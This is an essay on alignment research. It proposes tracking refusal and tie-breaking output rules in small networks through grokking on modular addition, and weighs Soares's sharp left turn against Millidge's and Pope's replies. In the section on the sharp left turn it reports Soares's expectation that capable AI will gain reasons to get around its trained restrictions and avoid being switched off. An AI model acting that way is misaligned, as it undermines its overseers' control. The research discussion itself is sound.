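# Output rules on algorithmic tasks as stand-ins for values, goals or preferences

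## Grokking, the sharp left turn and the experiment that would join them

An output rule only constrains which output a neural network gives for each input. For example, a network that adds numbers might have a rule to give no answer whenever the first number is 5. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, usually care more about an AI's values, goals and preferences, but these are hard to identify precisely in a large system. Some researchers therefore want to study output rules in very small networks as a stand-in, hoping the findings carry over to values, goals and preferences.

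The main question is whether alignment survives a sudden gain in capability. Small networks that learn arithmetic sometimes go through such a gain, which researchers call grokking. For a long time they can do little more than repeat the examples they have seen, and then they abruptly start to answer new ones correctly. If a network followed an output rule before grokking, one could check whether it still does afterwards.

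### Adding on a clock with 97 hours

Algorithmic tasks are small tasks in which an exact rule determines every right answer. One example is addition modulo 97, where counting returns to 0 after 96, just as a clock starts again after 12. So 50 + 60 gives 13, which is what remains of 110 after subtracting 97. Each of the two numbers can take 97 values, so there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions, each with exactly one right answer.

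In the set-up that *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) introduced, the network sees part of the table of sums, with answers, and has to fill in the rest without being given the rule. Every number reaches the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbol for 13 shows that it comes after 12. For each question, the network scores every possible answer, and the answer with the highest score counts as its reply. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, in many small steps that raise the scores of the right answers. The researcher uses the remaining questions only as a test. Blind guessing would get about 1% of them right.

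### A long plateau and then a jump

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small network on 1,882 of the 9,409 sums and held out the other 7,527. By step 1,000 the network answered every training question correctly. Its accuracy on the held-out questions stayed at about 20% for thousands of steps, then rose sharply and passed 99% at step 33,000. Chance is about 1%, so the network had already learned part of the pattern before the jump, although Manir and Rupa call 20% near chance. In the more extreme example that made grokking famous, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted the training questions in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do equally well on the rest.

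The network keeps changing during the plateau even though it already gets every training question right. In most experiments this is partly because of weight decay, a training pressure that shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need only small ones. Memorizing two thousand separate sums takes large weights, while a method that works for every sum needs smaller ones. Once both give the right answers on the training questions, weight decay therefore favours the method. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows this trade-off with a simpler task, deciding whether the first three digits of a string of thirty 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. Just before the network generalized, its error on the training examples rose slightly while its weights shrank.

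Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, were the first to work out what method such a network ends up with. Their network did addition modulo 113, in effect by adding numbers as rotations around a circle. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for a handful of whole numbers k (five in the network they studied most closely), and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers using the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for the sine, which gives the angle of the sum. Finally, it scores each candidate answer c by adding up terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). Every term reaches its maximum when c is the right answer, while for wrong answers the five terms largely cancel. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies, performance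 fell to chance, and when they deleted all the others, it improved slightly.

Knowing the method, they looked for traces of it in earlier snapshots of the network and found them well before the jump. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized. The clock method then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, with no visible effect on the test results. Those improved suddenly only in the last stretch, up to about pass 14,000, while weight decay was removing what the network had memorized. This counts against an older guess, one of several that Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) review in *A Survey on Grokking*, that a network moves at random among solutions that fit its training data until it happens to reach a general one. Because the network's answers change suddenly while its weights change gradually, anyone who compares a network "before" and "after" grokking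 has to decide which change they mean.

Grokking is less dependable than the standard picture suggests. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) repeatedly trained a network of about 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10, using different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). Without weight decay, 20% of runs generalized. The share rose to 27% and then 90% as weight decay increased, but fell to zero at the strongest setting. Ootani also ran the same 300 seeds on one processor thread and on four, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and hence the rounding. This reversed the outcome for 49 seeds, though the overall success rate barely changed. These networks generalize soon after they memorize, so they are not a perfect match for the long plateau at modulo 97, but Manir and Rupa's runs also vary a good deal. In five runs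 of one network, four grokked after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not grokked when training stopped at step 400,000.

Researchers disagree about how much of this depends on weight decay. Manir and Rupa call it the dominant control. One of their simpler networks did best at a setting of 0.001 and could not even memorize at 0.002, but their transformer, the type of network behind language models, grokked in every run at settings from 0.1 to 5. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) treats weight decay as secondary to the architecture and the data. (The "misalignment" here is geometric and unrelated to AI alignment.) Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other check on overfitting. However, the division run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, and Bertolotti and Cazzola cite networks that grokked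 even under a pressure towards larger weights. Weight decay usually matters, but it does not seem to be strictly necessary.

### Two opposite predictions about alignment

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted a far larger jump, the sharp left turn, in his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that some AI will eventually generalize far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will fail to generalize with it. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped apes to leave descendants by giving them hunger and sexual desire, but when humans became clever enough to pursue that goal directly, they invented condoms instead. Soares thinks capability holds up better because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, while nothing comparable pulls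 an AI's aims towards the ones its developers intended. He also expects a capable AI to acquire reasons to get around its trained restrictions, since most aims are easier to achieve if nobody switches it off. A more recent essay, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, argues that an AI with a bad habit in calculating logarithms will notice when its model of a bridge goes wrong and can fix the habit, but that it would get no such signal if one of its values were slightly wrong.

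Beren Millidge argues the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, and Millidge sees evidence of this in how developers train language models. They often use a reward model, which scores outputs by how good people would find them and can be as simple as a single layer on top of a much larger network. If judgement is that easy to learn, it should generalize to new situations better than skill does. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the analogy with human evolution. Pope argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on so much of what they learned. Language models already absorb human knowledge in bulk, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap from them.

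Millidge's argument seems stronger on what a system knows than on what motivates it. A system can judge well what people want and still not act on that judgement. Soares's prediction is about what the system acts on, which the size of a reward model does not settle. Neither side can point to a clear case of a sharp left turn, which is one reason to look for a small-scale analogue.

### The proposed experiment

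A researcher picks an arithmetic task and adds an "alignment property", which in practice is an output rule. For example, the network might have to give a special "no answer" output for certain numbers, or choose the even answer where the task accepts several. The training examples show both the arithmetic and the rule, but the researcher holds out some questions to which the rule applies, to test whether the network follows it on questions that were not in its training data. The researcher then continues training through the jump, saving a copy of the network at regular intervals and measuring how often it gets the held-out arithmetic right and how often it follows the rule.

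If arithmetic accuracy jumps to 99% while obedience to the output rule stays flat or drops, the result would look like a small-scale sharp left turn. If obedience on unseen questions rises with accuracy or before it, the result would look more like what Millidge expects.

Work on grokking already shows some of what this experiment would need. A single run would prove very little, because changing the seed or thread count can change the result. The "before" measurement has to come early, because the general method starts to form thousands of steps before it shows in the test results. The "after" measurement needs repeating, because networks can lose accuracy long after grokking. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), 4 of 20 networks had failed to keep their accuracy after 20,000 passes through the data. A rule that broke down that late might simply be failing along with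 the arithmetic.

Algorithmic tasks are appealing stand-ins because they are quick to run and easy to inspect. Manir and Rupa's run of 400,000 steps took about ten minutes on a laptop graphics card, so a researcher can repeat such a run hundreds of times. Pearce and colleagues compare modular addition to the fruit fly, which biologists use because it is small and quick to study. There are only 9,409 possible questions, so a researcher can check the rule on every possible input, which is impossible for a language model. Researchers can also look inside the network for the part that carries out the rule, as Nanda and colleagues did.

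That last advantage has limits. Nanda in retrospect values *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the first write-up of the modulo 113 work, as a proof of concept. But he admits that some details of this small network remained unclear, and that real models are far more complicated. Ootani could read every weight of an even smaller network and did not find the numbers laid out on the expected circle.

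As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that follows a designated alignment property through grokking. The nearest results come from fine-tuning language models, which means training an existing model further. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) discusses experiments in which models of several families and sizes picked up a misaligned tendency within a narrow window of training steps. Alignment can therefore change abruptly during training. But those experiments trained the misalignment in directly, and they involved no leap in ability, so they did not test whether an existing good property would survive one.

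If someone ran the experiment and the rule survived every time, they would know that the network gives the required outputs for the designated numbers both before and after it learns to add. It is unclear how much this would bear on Soares's concern. He expected AI systems to keep improving on measures of alignment before the turn, and thought this would create a false sense of security. He was worried about systems with aims of their own in domains far from their training, whereas the adding network answers one kind of question, and its test questions come from the same table as its training questions. A value, in the ordinary sense, is a general standard that guides choices in many kinds of situation, including new ones, and that people weigh against other standards. The experiment is worth running as a test of alignment only if a fixed response to certain numbers is enough like a value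 for findings about the response to apply to values.

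## Two kinds of output rule: refusing some inputs and choosing among equivalent answers

Whether a fixed response to certain numbers resembles a value depends partly on what the network has to do and how much of that the training examples specify. An output rule is a function that maps each input to the set of outputs it permits. For addition modulo 97, an input is a pair (a, b) of numbers from 0 to 96. A network obeys the rule on an input if its highest-scoring output is in the permitted set. Refusal rules and tie-breaking rules place quite different demands on a network. A refusal rule requires it to give "no answer" for certain numbers, while a tie-breaking rule requires it to choose among several right answers, for example by picking the even one.

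### Refusing ten of the numbers

For a refusal rule, the researcher adds a "no answer" output to the usual 97 and chooses a set S of forbidden numbers. The required output is then:

- "no answer" if a is in S or b is in S
- (a + b) mod 97 otherwise

Suppose S contains the ten multiples of ten from 0 to 90. The network must answer 49 + 62 with 14, but it must refuse 50 + 61, which has the same answer, because 50 is in S. The 87 permitted numbers form 87² = 7,569 pairs, so the network must refuse the other 1,840 of the 97² = 9,409 pairs, or 19.6%.

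Training treats these refusals like any other entries in the table. Power and colleagues trained networks on a table with a comparable split, using division when the second number was odd and subtraction when it was even, and the networks generalized. So a network can, in principle, learn a rule that depends on which numbers appear in the question. To measure how well a network follows the refusal rule, a researcher needs both the share of forbidden pairs it refuses and the share of permitted pairs it wrongly refuses, because a network that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

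If every training label follows the rule, the network could not have answered the inputs it refuses, although the word "refusal" suggests that it could. Every training example that contains 50 is labelled "no answer", so the network has no way to learn that 50 + 61 makes 14. A researcher who wants a network to withhold answers it can give would have to teach it the sums first and the refusals afterwards.

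The researcher could also draw 1,840 pairs at random and require "no answer" for those. The number of refusals would be the same, but the network could only memorize the list because there would be no pattern to learn. Knowing that 12 + 40 is on the list does not help predict whether 12 + 41 is, so held-out pairs cannot be used to test whether the network has learned the rule.

In a similar study, *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) replaced 35% of the training answers in modular addition with random ones. Without weight decay or similar measures, the network memorized the wrong answers and still got nearly all the test questions right. It used different neurons for each. When they deleted the neurons with the least periodic weights (periodic weights are a sign of the clock method), the network stopped giving the memorized wrong answers but kept its test accuracy. Deleting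 the most periodic neurons had the opposite effect. A network might store a random list of refusals in a similar way, although refusals, unlike random wrong answers, all share one output.

### Why the test can use new pairs but not new numbers

Each number occurs in 193 pairs. If the training set is a random fifth of the table, 50 appears in about 39 training pairs and about 154 held-out ones. The held-out pairs are a fair test of the refusal rule because the network has been trained on examples containing 50 and has to extend the refusal to new pairs that contain it.

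A person who saw refusals for 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 80 might well guess that 90 is forbidden too. It would be more impressive if the network extended the rule to a new number in this way, but it cannot, because it receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes the usual format, in which each question is a string of four such symbols, called tokens: the first number, the operation, the second number and an equals sign. The network represents each token by a vector, a list of weights that starts out random. If the network has separate vectors for inputs and outputs, a number's input vector gets information only from training examples with that number in the question.

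Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, give a one-line proof of the resulting limit. Write L(D, w) for the output that a learning method gives for input w after training on data D, and let τ be an operation that swaps two symbols. The proof needs two assumptions:

- L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), meaning that swapping the symbols in both training and testing makes no difference.
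- τ(D) = D, meaning that the swap leaves the training data as they were.

If neither 90 nor 91 occurs in any training question, swapping them leaves the data unchanged. Then L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), so the method treats w and its swapped version alike. Training starts from random weights, so over many runs the network is as likely to give any particular output for 90 + 3 as for 91 + 3, even though the rule requires it to refuse the first and answer the second with 94.

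Brugiapaglia and colleagues also tested this with two-letter words, which were correct if both letters were the same. They trained small networks on words made from the letters A to X, then tested them on words with Y and Z. When each letter was a separate symbol, the networks showed no sign of distinguishing YY from YZ in 40 repetitions. When each letter was encoded as a pattern of bits that could overlap with other letters' patterns, the networks partly generalized. The limit therefore comes from the encoding and would not apply in the same way to a network that received numbers as strings of digits.

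Weight decay makes the vectors for untrained numbers alike within a single run as well. An input vector without training examples receives no corrections, so it only shrinks. At the settings Power and colleagues used for most of their experiments, it loses a thousandth of its length at every step, which leaves less than 0.01% of the original length after 10,000 steps. The vectors for 90 and 91 would both end up close to zero.

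Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved that once a network fits its training data well, weight decay pulls together the output vectors of tokens that never occur as answers until they are nearly identical. They found a similar collapse among the 99 unused tokens in Google's Gemma 3 language models. Those models use the same vectors for input and output, so the collapse also makes new symbols hard to tell apart when they appear in a question.

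However, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, proved that transformers can handle symbols absent from training if the task depends only on relations between symbols, such as whether two are the same, and the training data are varied enough. A rule such as "refuse when both numbers are equal" might therefore extend to a new number, but a rule about ten particular numbers cannot, because it depends on the identity of each number.

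A researcher can also build knowledge about numbers into the network. In one set-up from *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) gave the vectors sine and cosine features before training. The symbols are then no longer interchangeable, so the proof does not apply.

### Choosing between two right answers

Ordinary addition modulo 97 has one right answer per question, so a tie-breaking rule would have no effect. The researcher can add a second right answer by allowing outputs from 0 to 193 and accepting any that leaves the right remainder after division by 97. If s is the sum modulo 97, both s and s + 97 are then right. For 50 + 60, the answers are 13 and 110. The rule "prefer smaller" picks 13, while "prefer even" picks 110. Exactly one of the two answers is always even, because they differ by an odd number.

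A network can follow "prefer even" without a concept of an even number, because the rule only renames the outputs. Every even output has the form 2k, with k between 0 and 96, and it is a right answer if 2k equals s modulo 97. Multiplying by 49 undoes the doubling, since 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97, so k = 49s modulo 97. For s = 13, 49 × 13 = 637, which is 55 more than a multiple of 97, so k = 55 and the even answer is 110.

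Each sum has its own k, so the 97 sums and the 97 even outputs match one to one. We can therefore turn "prefer smaller" into "prefer even" by swapping the names of s and s + 97 whenever s is odd and leaving the other names alone. For example, 13 becomes 110 and 14 stays 14.

Training does not depend on these names, provided that each output has its own vector of weights and that all these vectors start as independent random draws from the same distribution. The argument goes step by step:

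1. Train network A on "prefer smaller". Give network B the same starting weights, but with the output vectors swapped according to the recipe, and train it on "prefer even".
2. At the start, B gives every output the score that A gives to its counterpart. For example, B's score for 110 is A's score for 13.
3. B therefore makes the same errors as A under different names and receives the same corrections, so the two networks still match after one step. By the same reasoning they match after every later step.
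4. B's starting weights were exactly as likely as A's, because the output vectors were independent draws from one distribution. Over many runs, networks with the two rules therefore memorize, stall and grok at the same times and equally often.

Rounding can still tip an individual run either way, but it does not favour one rule over the other.

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves this symmetry for a two-layer network on modular addition. The proof allows any renaming of the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers, and it extends to weight decay and to Adam, the training method used in most grokking experiments. An earlier paper, *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020), lists which training methods, starting weights and penalties on large weights preserve such symmetries.

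Power and colleagues used the same idea when they pointed out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 97 are the same task with the numbers relabeled. Consistent with this, subtraction and division needed about the same amount of training data in their experiments.

"Prefer smaller" is ordinary modular addition with 97 unused outputs. If every label follows "prefer even", the network is therefore doing the original task with no additional rule, and tracking this "preference" through grokking would show nothing beyond what grokking on plain addition already shows.

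The results could even mislead. Every training example lowers the scores of outputs other than its label, and odd outputs are never labels, so the network may stop giving odd answers long before it can add. Obedience to the rule would then rise well ahead of accuracy, as we would expect of alignment if Millidge's argument is right, but the network would only have learned which outputs never occur as labels.

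The symmetry fails if the network uses the same vectors for input and output, because 13 can be an operand or an answer, while 110 can only be an answer. It also fails if the network writes its answers digit by digit, because all even numbers end in one of five digits.

### Rules that look at the operands, and labels that disagree

Some tie-breaking rules, such as "give the ordinary sum", do add something to learn. This rule picks 13 for 6 + 7 and 110 for 50 + 60, although both answers are right for both questions. Renaming the outputs can't turn it into "prefer smaller", because a renaming must give 13 the same new name everywhere. To follow the rule, the network has to work out whether the two numbers add up to 97 or more, as well as find the remainder. Refusal rules also depend on the operands, as in the examples of 50 + 61 and 49 + 62.

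A researcher might also try to teach a weaker preference by labelling 80% of the examples with the even answer and 20% with the odd one. This teaches the network a frequency. If the network gives probability p to the even answer and 1 − p to the odd one, the standard training loss averages −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8. A network trained to this point gives the even answer every time if the researcher always takes the highest-scoring output, but only four times out of five if the researcher samples outputs according to their probabilities. The 80% is how often even labels occurred, not how strongly the network favours even answers over anything else. If each question keeps a single fixed label, the network can also memorize which questions had the odd answer, and the frequency will then show only on new questions.

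### What the labels settle and what they leave open

The experiment also depends on when the labels follow the rule. In the simplest design, every label does, so following the rule on a new pair is part of getting the right answer. If the network follows the rule at the end, it is doing what training rewarded before, during and after grokking.

A researcher can instead teach the rule first and then leave it out of the labels. For a tie-breaking rule, the second stage would accept either answer. For a refusal rule, the second stage would contain no forbidden numbers. Labelling 50 + 61 with 14 in the second stage would be a different experiment, because it would train the network to break the rule. Randomly labelling 50 + 60 with 13 or 110 would also be a different experiment, because it would teach the network an even split.

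But leaving out the forbidden numbers means their vectors no longer receive corrections, so weight decay shrinks them, and the refusals might fade for that reason alone. The researcher could prevent this by freezing the vectors, one of the measures Lazić and colleagues use against collapse.

The remaining option is to accept either answer on every input but show the preferred one on only some. This needs a loss that doesn't depend on how the network divides probability between the two right answers. One such loss is −log(p(s) + p(s + 97)), where p(s) is the probability that the network gives to s. It reaches its minimum when the two probabilities add up to 1. *Loss-sensitive Training of Probabilistic Conditional Random Fields* (2011) contrasts losses of this kind with the standard method of raising the likelihood of every right answer, which also requires an equal split. *Neural Learning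 of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (2020) points out that with the standard method, a network that has correctly settled on one answer can still incur a large penalty for not giving the others.

Methods that avoid this penalty already exist for puzzles. *Proximal Targets* (2026) uses Sudoku puzzles with up to 64 listed solutions. It trains a network towards whichever solution is nearest to the network's current draft, whereas the standard approach fixes one solution per puzzle in advance.

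Only these last two designs leave the network's later behaviour open, because each has a point at which the network could drop the rule without penalty. Even then, "prefer even" can generalise less widely than its name suggests. If some questions with the sum 13 have the label 110 and others accept both 13 and 110, the network may well carry 110 over from the first group to the second.

When each output has its own symbol, "prefer even" is a set of 97 unrelated choices. If no label shows the preferred answer for the sum 13, swapping the outputs 13 and 110 leaves the training data unchanged, so the argument of Brugiapaglia and colleagues applies to outputs as well. The network will favour the even answer, 110, in about half of all runs, no matter how many other sums had even labels.

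### How networks fill gaps in ambiguous data

When a network can represent several rules that fit its training data, its behaviour on new inputs depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to generalize in one way and not another. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, measured this bias by training networks on as little as one example. In one task, the example paired a string of ten a's with a string of twenty b's. This fits at least three rules: double the length, add ten, or always give twenty b's. They then tested 100 networks, trained from different random seeds, on strings of other lengths and counted how many followed one rule perfectly.

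The answer depended heavily on the type of network. All the transformers gave twenty b's whatever the input. Among LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, 95% of one version added ten to the input's length. When the example was twice as long, 94% of the same version doubled the length instead. None of these networks had received any information about which rule was right. Changing the networks' size and other settings reversed the bias in only 3 of 136 cases.

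Counting only the networks that follow a rule perfectly misses weaker tendencies, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni added a second measure. They showed the network a candidate rule's answers to the test questions one at a time, retraining it after each. Before revealing each answer, they recorded −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that answer. A low total means the network learns the rule easily.

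They used both measures in a task with four training strings of nine letters, such as aaaabaaaa, for which the right output was b. The network could learn to output either the middle letter or the fifth letter, which are the same in these strings. In one version, 5% of the LSTMs followed the middle-letter rule perfectly and none followed the fifth-letter rule perfectly, but the totals were 31 for the middle letter and 62 for the fifth. Among transformers, 69% followed the middle-letter rule perfectly, which suggested that they were sensitive to nested structure.

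Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, showed that this conclusion depended on which rules gave different answers on the test. The training strings also fit a third rule, which is to output the rarest letter. In the original test strings the rarest letter was always in the middle, so the middle-letter and rarest-letter rules gave the same answers. Wilson and Frank added strings such as abaaa, where the middle letter is a and the rarest is b. On the new test, 79% of the transformers followed the rarest-letter rule perfectly and none followed the middle-letter rule.

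A tie-breaking experiment could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the researcher shows the preferred answer only for pairs that add up to less than 97, where it is always the ordinary sum s, and accepts either answer for the other 4,656 pairs. These labels fit both "prefer smaller" and "give the ordinary sum". If the network then answers 50 + 60 with 110, it seems to have learned the ordinary sum. But the labels also fit the rule "give the larger answer when both numbers are at least 49, and the smaller answer otherwise", which also gives 110. The two rules differ on pairs such as 10 + 90, where the ordinary sum is 100 and the other rule gives 3. A researcher who tested only pairs with both numbers at least 49 could not tell which of the two rules the network had learned.

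## What a preference, a goal and a value require beyond a fixed output

By testing every pair of numbers, a researcher can learn exactly which output rule a network follows. For example, it might refuse every question that contains a forbidden number, or always give the even answer. The ordinary words for this behaviour, "refuse" and "prefer", suggest more than a fixed output rule. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have described what else these words imply in enough detail to check each output rule against it.

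### Preferences and changing options

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". Decision theorists write X ≽ Y when X is at least as good as Y for the agent in question. They usually assume two things about this ranking:

- Completeness: for any options X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

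People do not always meet these standards. Someone may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than losing the giant panda, so their ranking is incomplete. Intransitive preferences can cost people money. For example, a stamp collector might prefer stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and be willing to pay 10 cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. Starting with A, the collector could swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with the original stamp and 30 cents less.

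Economists often infer preferences from choices. In the simplest method, an agent weakly prefers X to Y if it picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. The choices reveal a stable ranking only if they are consistent across different sets. Under one standard condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, an agent that picks X when Y is available must not pick Y and reject X from any other set that contains both.

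For the rule "prefer even", the natural options are the two right answers to each question, such as 13 and 110 for 50 + 60. Each of the network's 194 outputs appears in only one pair, so its choices give 97 comparisons out of a possible 18,721. The resulting ranking is far from complete, and it cannot violate transitivity because no two comparisons share an option. The network could be inconsistent only by picking 13 for one question and 110 for another with the same two right answers. The rule "give the ordinary sum" requires this, so it does not express a preference between outputs.

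The network's scores put all the outputs for a question in a complete and transitive order, but so do the scores of an untrained network with random weights, so such a ranking is not enough to show a preference. It would be more informative to remove the top answer and see which comes second. Someone who prefers tea to coffee will normally take coffee when the tea has run out. If every training label was even, training would not similarly favour 13, the odd answer, as the second choice for 50 + 60, because it only ever treated 13 as wrong. Labelling 80% of examples with the even answer and 20% with the odd one would put 13 second, and in this respect it comes closer to teaching a preference.

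The refusal rule raises a different problem, because the network reverses its choice between the same two options. Those options are presumably to answer or to refuse, and the network answers 49 + 62 but refuses 50 + 61. People do this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in a bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. We can make the guest consistent by describing the options more finely, so that "take the last apple" and "take an apple and leave an orange" are different options. Similarly, we could say that the network prefers refusing a question that contains 50 to answering it. But the network only ever chooses between those two options when a question contains 50, so nothing it does on other questions could count against that ranking.

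How serious these gaps are depends on what preferences are. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining them by choices, without reference to mental states. This suits experiments on networks, because a researcher would only have to vary the options, not decide whether a network has a mind. For example, with outputs up to 290, the question 50 + 60 has three right answers: 13, 110 and 207. Extra symbols in the question could mark some of them as unavailable. If the network learned in training to choose 13 over 110 and 110 over 207, the researcher could then test whether it chose 13 over 207.

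Mentalist philosophers reply that preferences are states of mind that underlie choices. What someone chooses to study depends on what they believe each course will lead to, so the same preference can produce different choices when beliefs change. People also seem to have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which lottery prize they win. On this view, machines, like plants and institutions, may behave as if they chose from a ranking but have no preferences. Functionalists take a middle position and identify preferences by the role they play in evaluating options and motivating action. The adding network fits both accounts poorly. It has no beliefs about what will happen if it answers 110, so no change in belief could lead it to answer 13 instead.

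### Two tic-tac-toe players

A goal is an outcome that a system steers towards from different starting points and despite obstacles. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a homing torpedo. It can find its target from the south or the west, which they call plasticity, and it returns to its course after a pod of whales diverts it, which they call persistence. They treat both as matters of degree and propose ways to measure them.

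The adding network can hardly show either. It receives a question, gives one output and stops, so it has no ongoing course of action that could be disturbed. Counting the 1,840 forbidden pairs as different starting points that all lead to "no answer" would be a weak test, because a network that refused every question would also pass it.

In the essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, alignment researcher Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe players that make the same moves. One applies minimax to the board and the rules, searching possible continuations for the best move against a perfect opponent. The other looks up each move in a giant table. If the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, while the table player loses to any sensible opponent. Shah concludes that a goal should let us predict what a system will do in new circumstances,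 and doubts that following the table should count as a goal of the second player.

Grokking makes the network less like the table player, because it stops relying on memorized sums and starts to calculate. But the calculation is fixed, whereas the minimax player takes the rules of the game as an input, so its moves change when the rules do. If the researcher decided that sums should now be modulo 89, the network would still answer modulo 97, because its input contains no information about the modulus. Likewise, if 51 became forbidden instead of 50, the network would go on refusing 50 until somebody retrained it.

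In the comments on the essay, one reader suggests that specifying the table in the first place involves goal-directed behaviour. The reply is that the behaviour was indeed selected for some goal, but that this goal need not be inside the AI system. The same applies to the refusal rule. The researcher wants ten numbers to go unanswered, and the network's outputs serve that goal whether or not the network has a goal of its own.

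### Do goals have to be inside the system?

AI researchers disagree about how much a goal requires, and their definitions of goal misgeneralization reflect this. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines it for agents that learn by trial and error to maximize a reward. Such an agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in a new environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". One agent in the paper learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin.

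To make "appears to optimize" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's path, one treating the system as an agent that pursues some reward and the other as a device that carries out a fixed policy. Their definition requires the agent explanation to make the observed path more probable on average. An output rule is hard to fit into this scheme because it is already a fixed policy and each "path" is one step long. Langosco and colleagues also like their setting because it separates capability (roughly, understanding how the environment works) from goals (roughly, the reward). In the adding network, the sums and the refusals are entries in one table of required outputs, and the researcher alone decides which to call capability and which to call alignment.

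Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a broader definition that applies to any learning system:

- A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there.
- Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well there, without tuning.
- Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal.

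This definition of goal misgeneralization explicitly requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it. Output rules largely meet this standard. "Refuse these ten numbers and add the rest" is a task, and a network that does it on held-out pairs behaves consistently with that goal. If the network answered 50 + 61 with 14 after grokking instead of refusing, and a little tuning would restore the refusal, this would count as goal misgeneralization.

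One of Shah and colleagues' own examples of a goal is almost as simple as a refusal rule. They gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" They describe the goal it had learned as asking the user at least one question before answering. However, they also want their examples to involve a non-trivial task. In an earlier essay, Shah excludes "the particular policy" as a goal, but admits that there is no theory yet of where to draw this line. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether a refusal rule counts as a goal, and readers have to judge for themselves.

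Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, ask for more. A system plans towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. They illustrate this with PlaNet, an AI agent that works in steps:

1. It estimates the current state of its environment.
2. It generates many possible sequences of actions.
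3. It predicts what each sequence would lead to.
4. It estimates the reward of each predicted result and refines its plan accordingly.

If the reward estimates are based on a robust representation of desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that a single neural network could make all these predictions and estimates implicitly in its weights. But such predictions wouldn't help an addition network, since its answer to one question doesn't affect the next question.

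The stricter definition seems closer to what worries Soares. Ngo and colleagues point out that if a planner's estimates of reward are wrong, better predictions can make matters worse, because the planner then pursues the wrong goal more competently. This is one way a gain in capability could turn a harmless flaw into a dangerous one. Learning to add 49 and 62 gives the adding network no new way to cause or prevent a refusal. The experiment could still show whether grokking disturbs the rule, but it would leave out the planning that makes misaligned goals dangerous.

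### What could outweigh a refusal?

Values are broader than goals. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist who studies values across cultures, describes them as beliefs that are tied to feelings, refer to desirable goals and serve as standards. They also go beyond specific actions and situations, unlike norms and attitudes. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the examples of honesty and obedience, which may matter at work, at school, in sport and in politics, with friends and with strangers. According to *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists hold that values relate to one another systematically.

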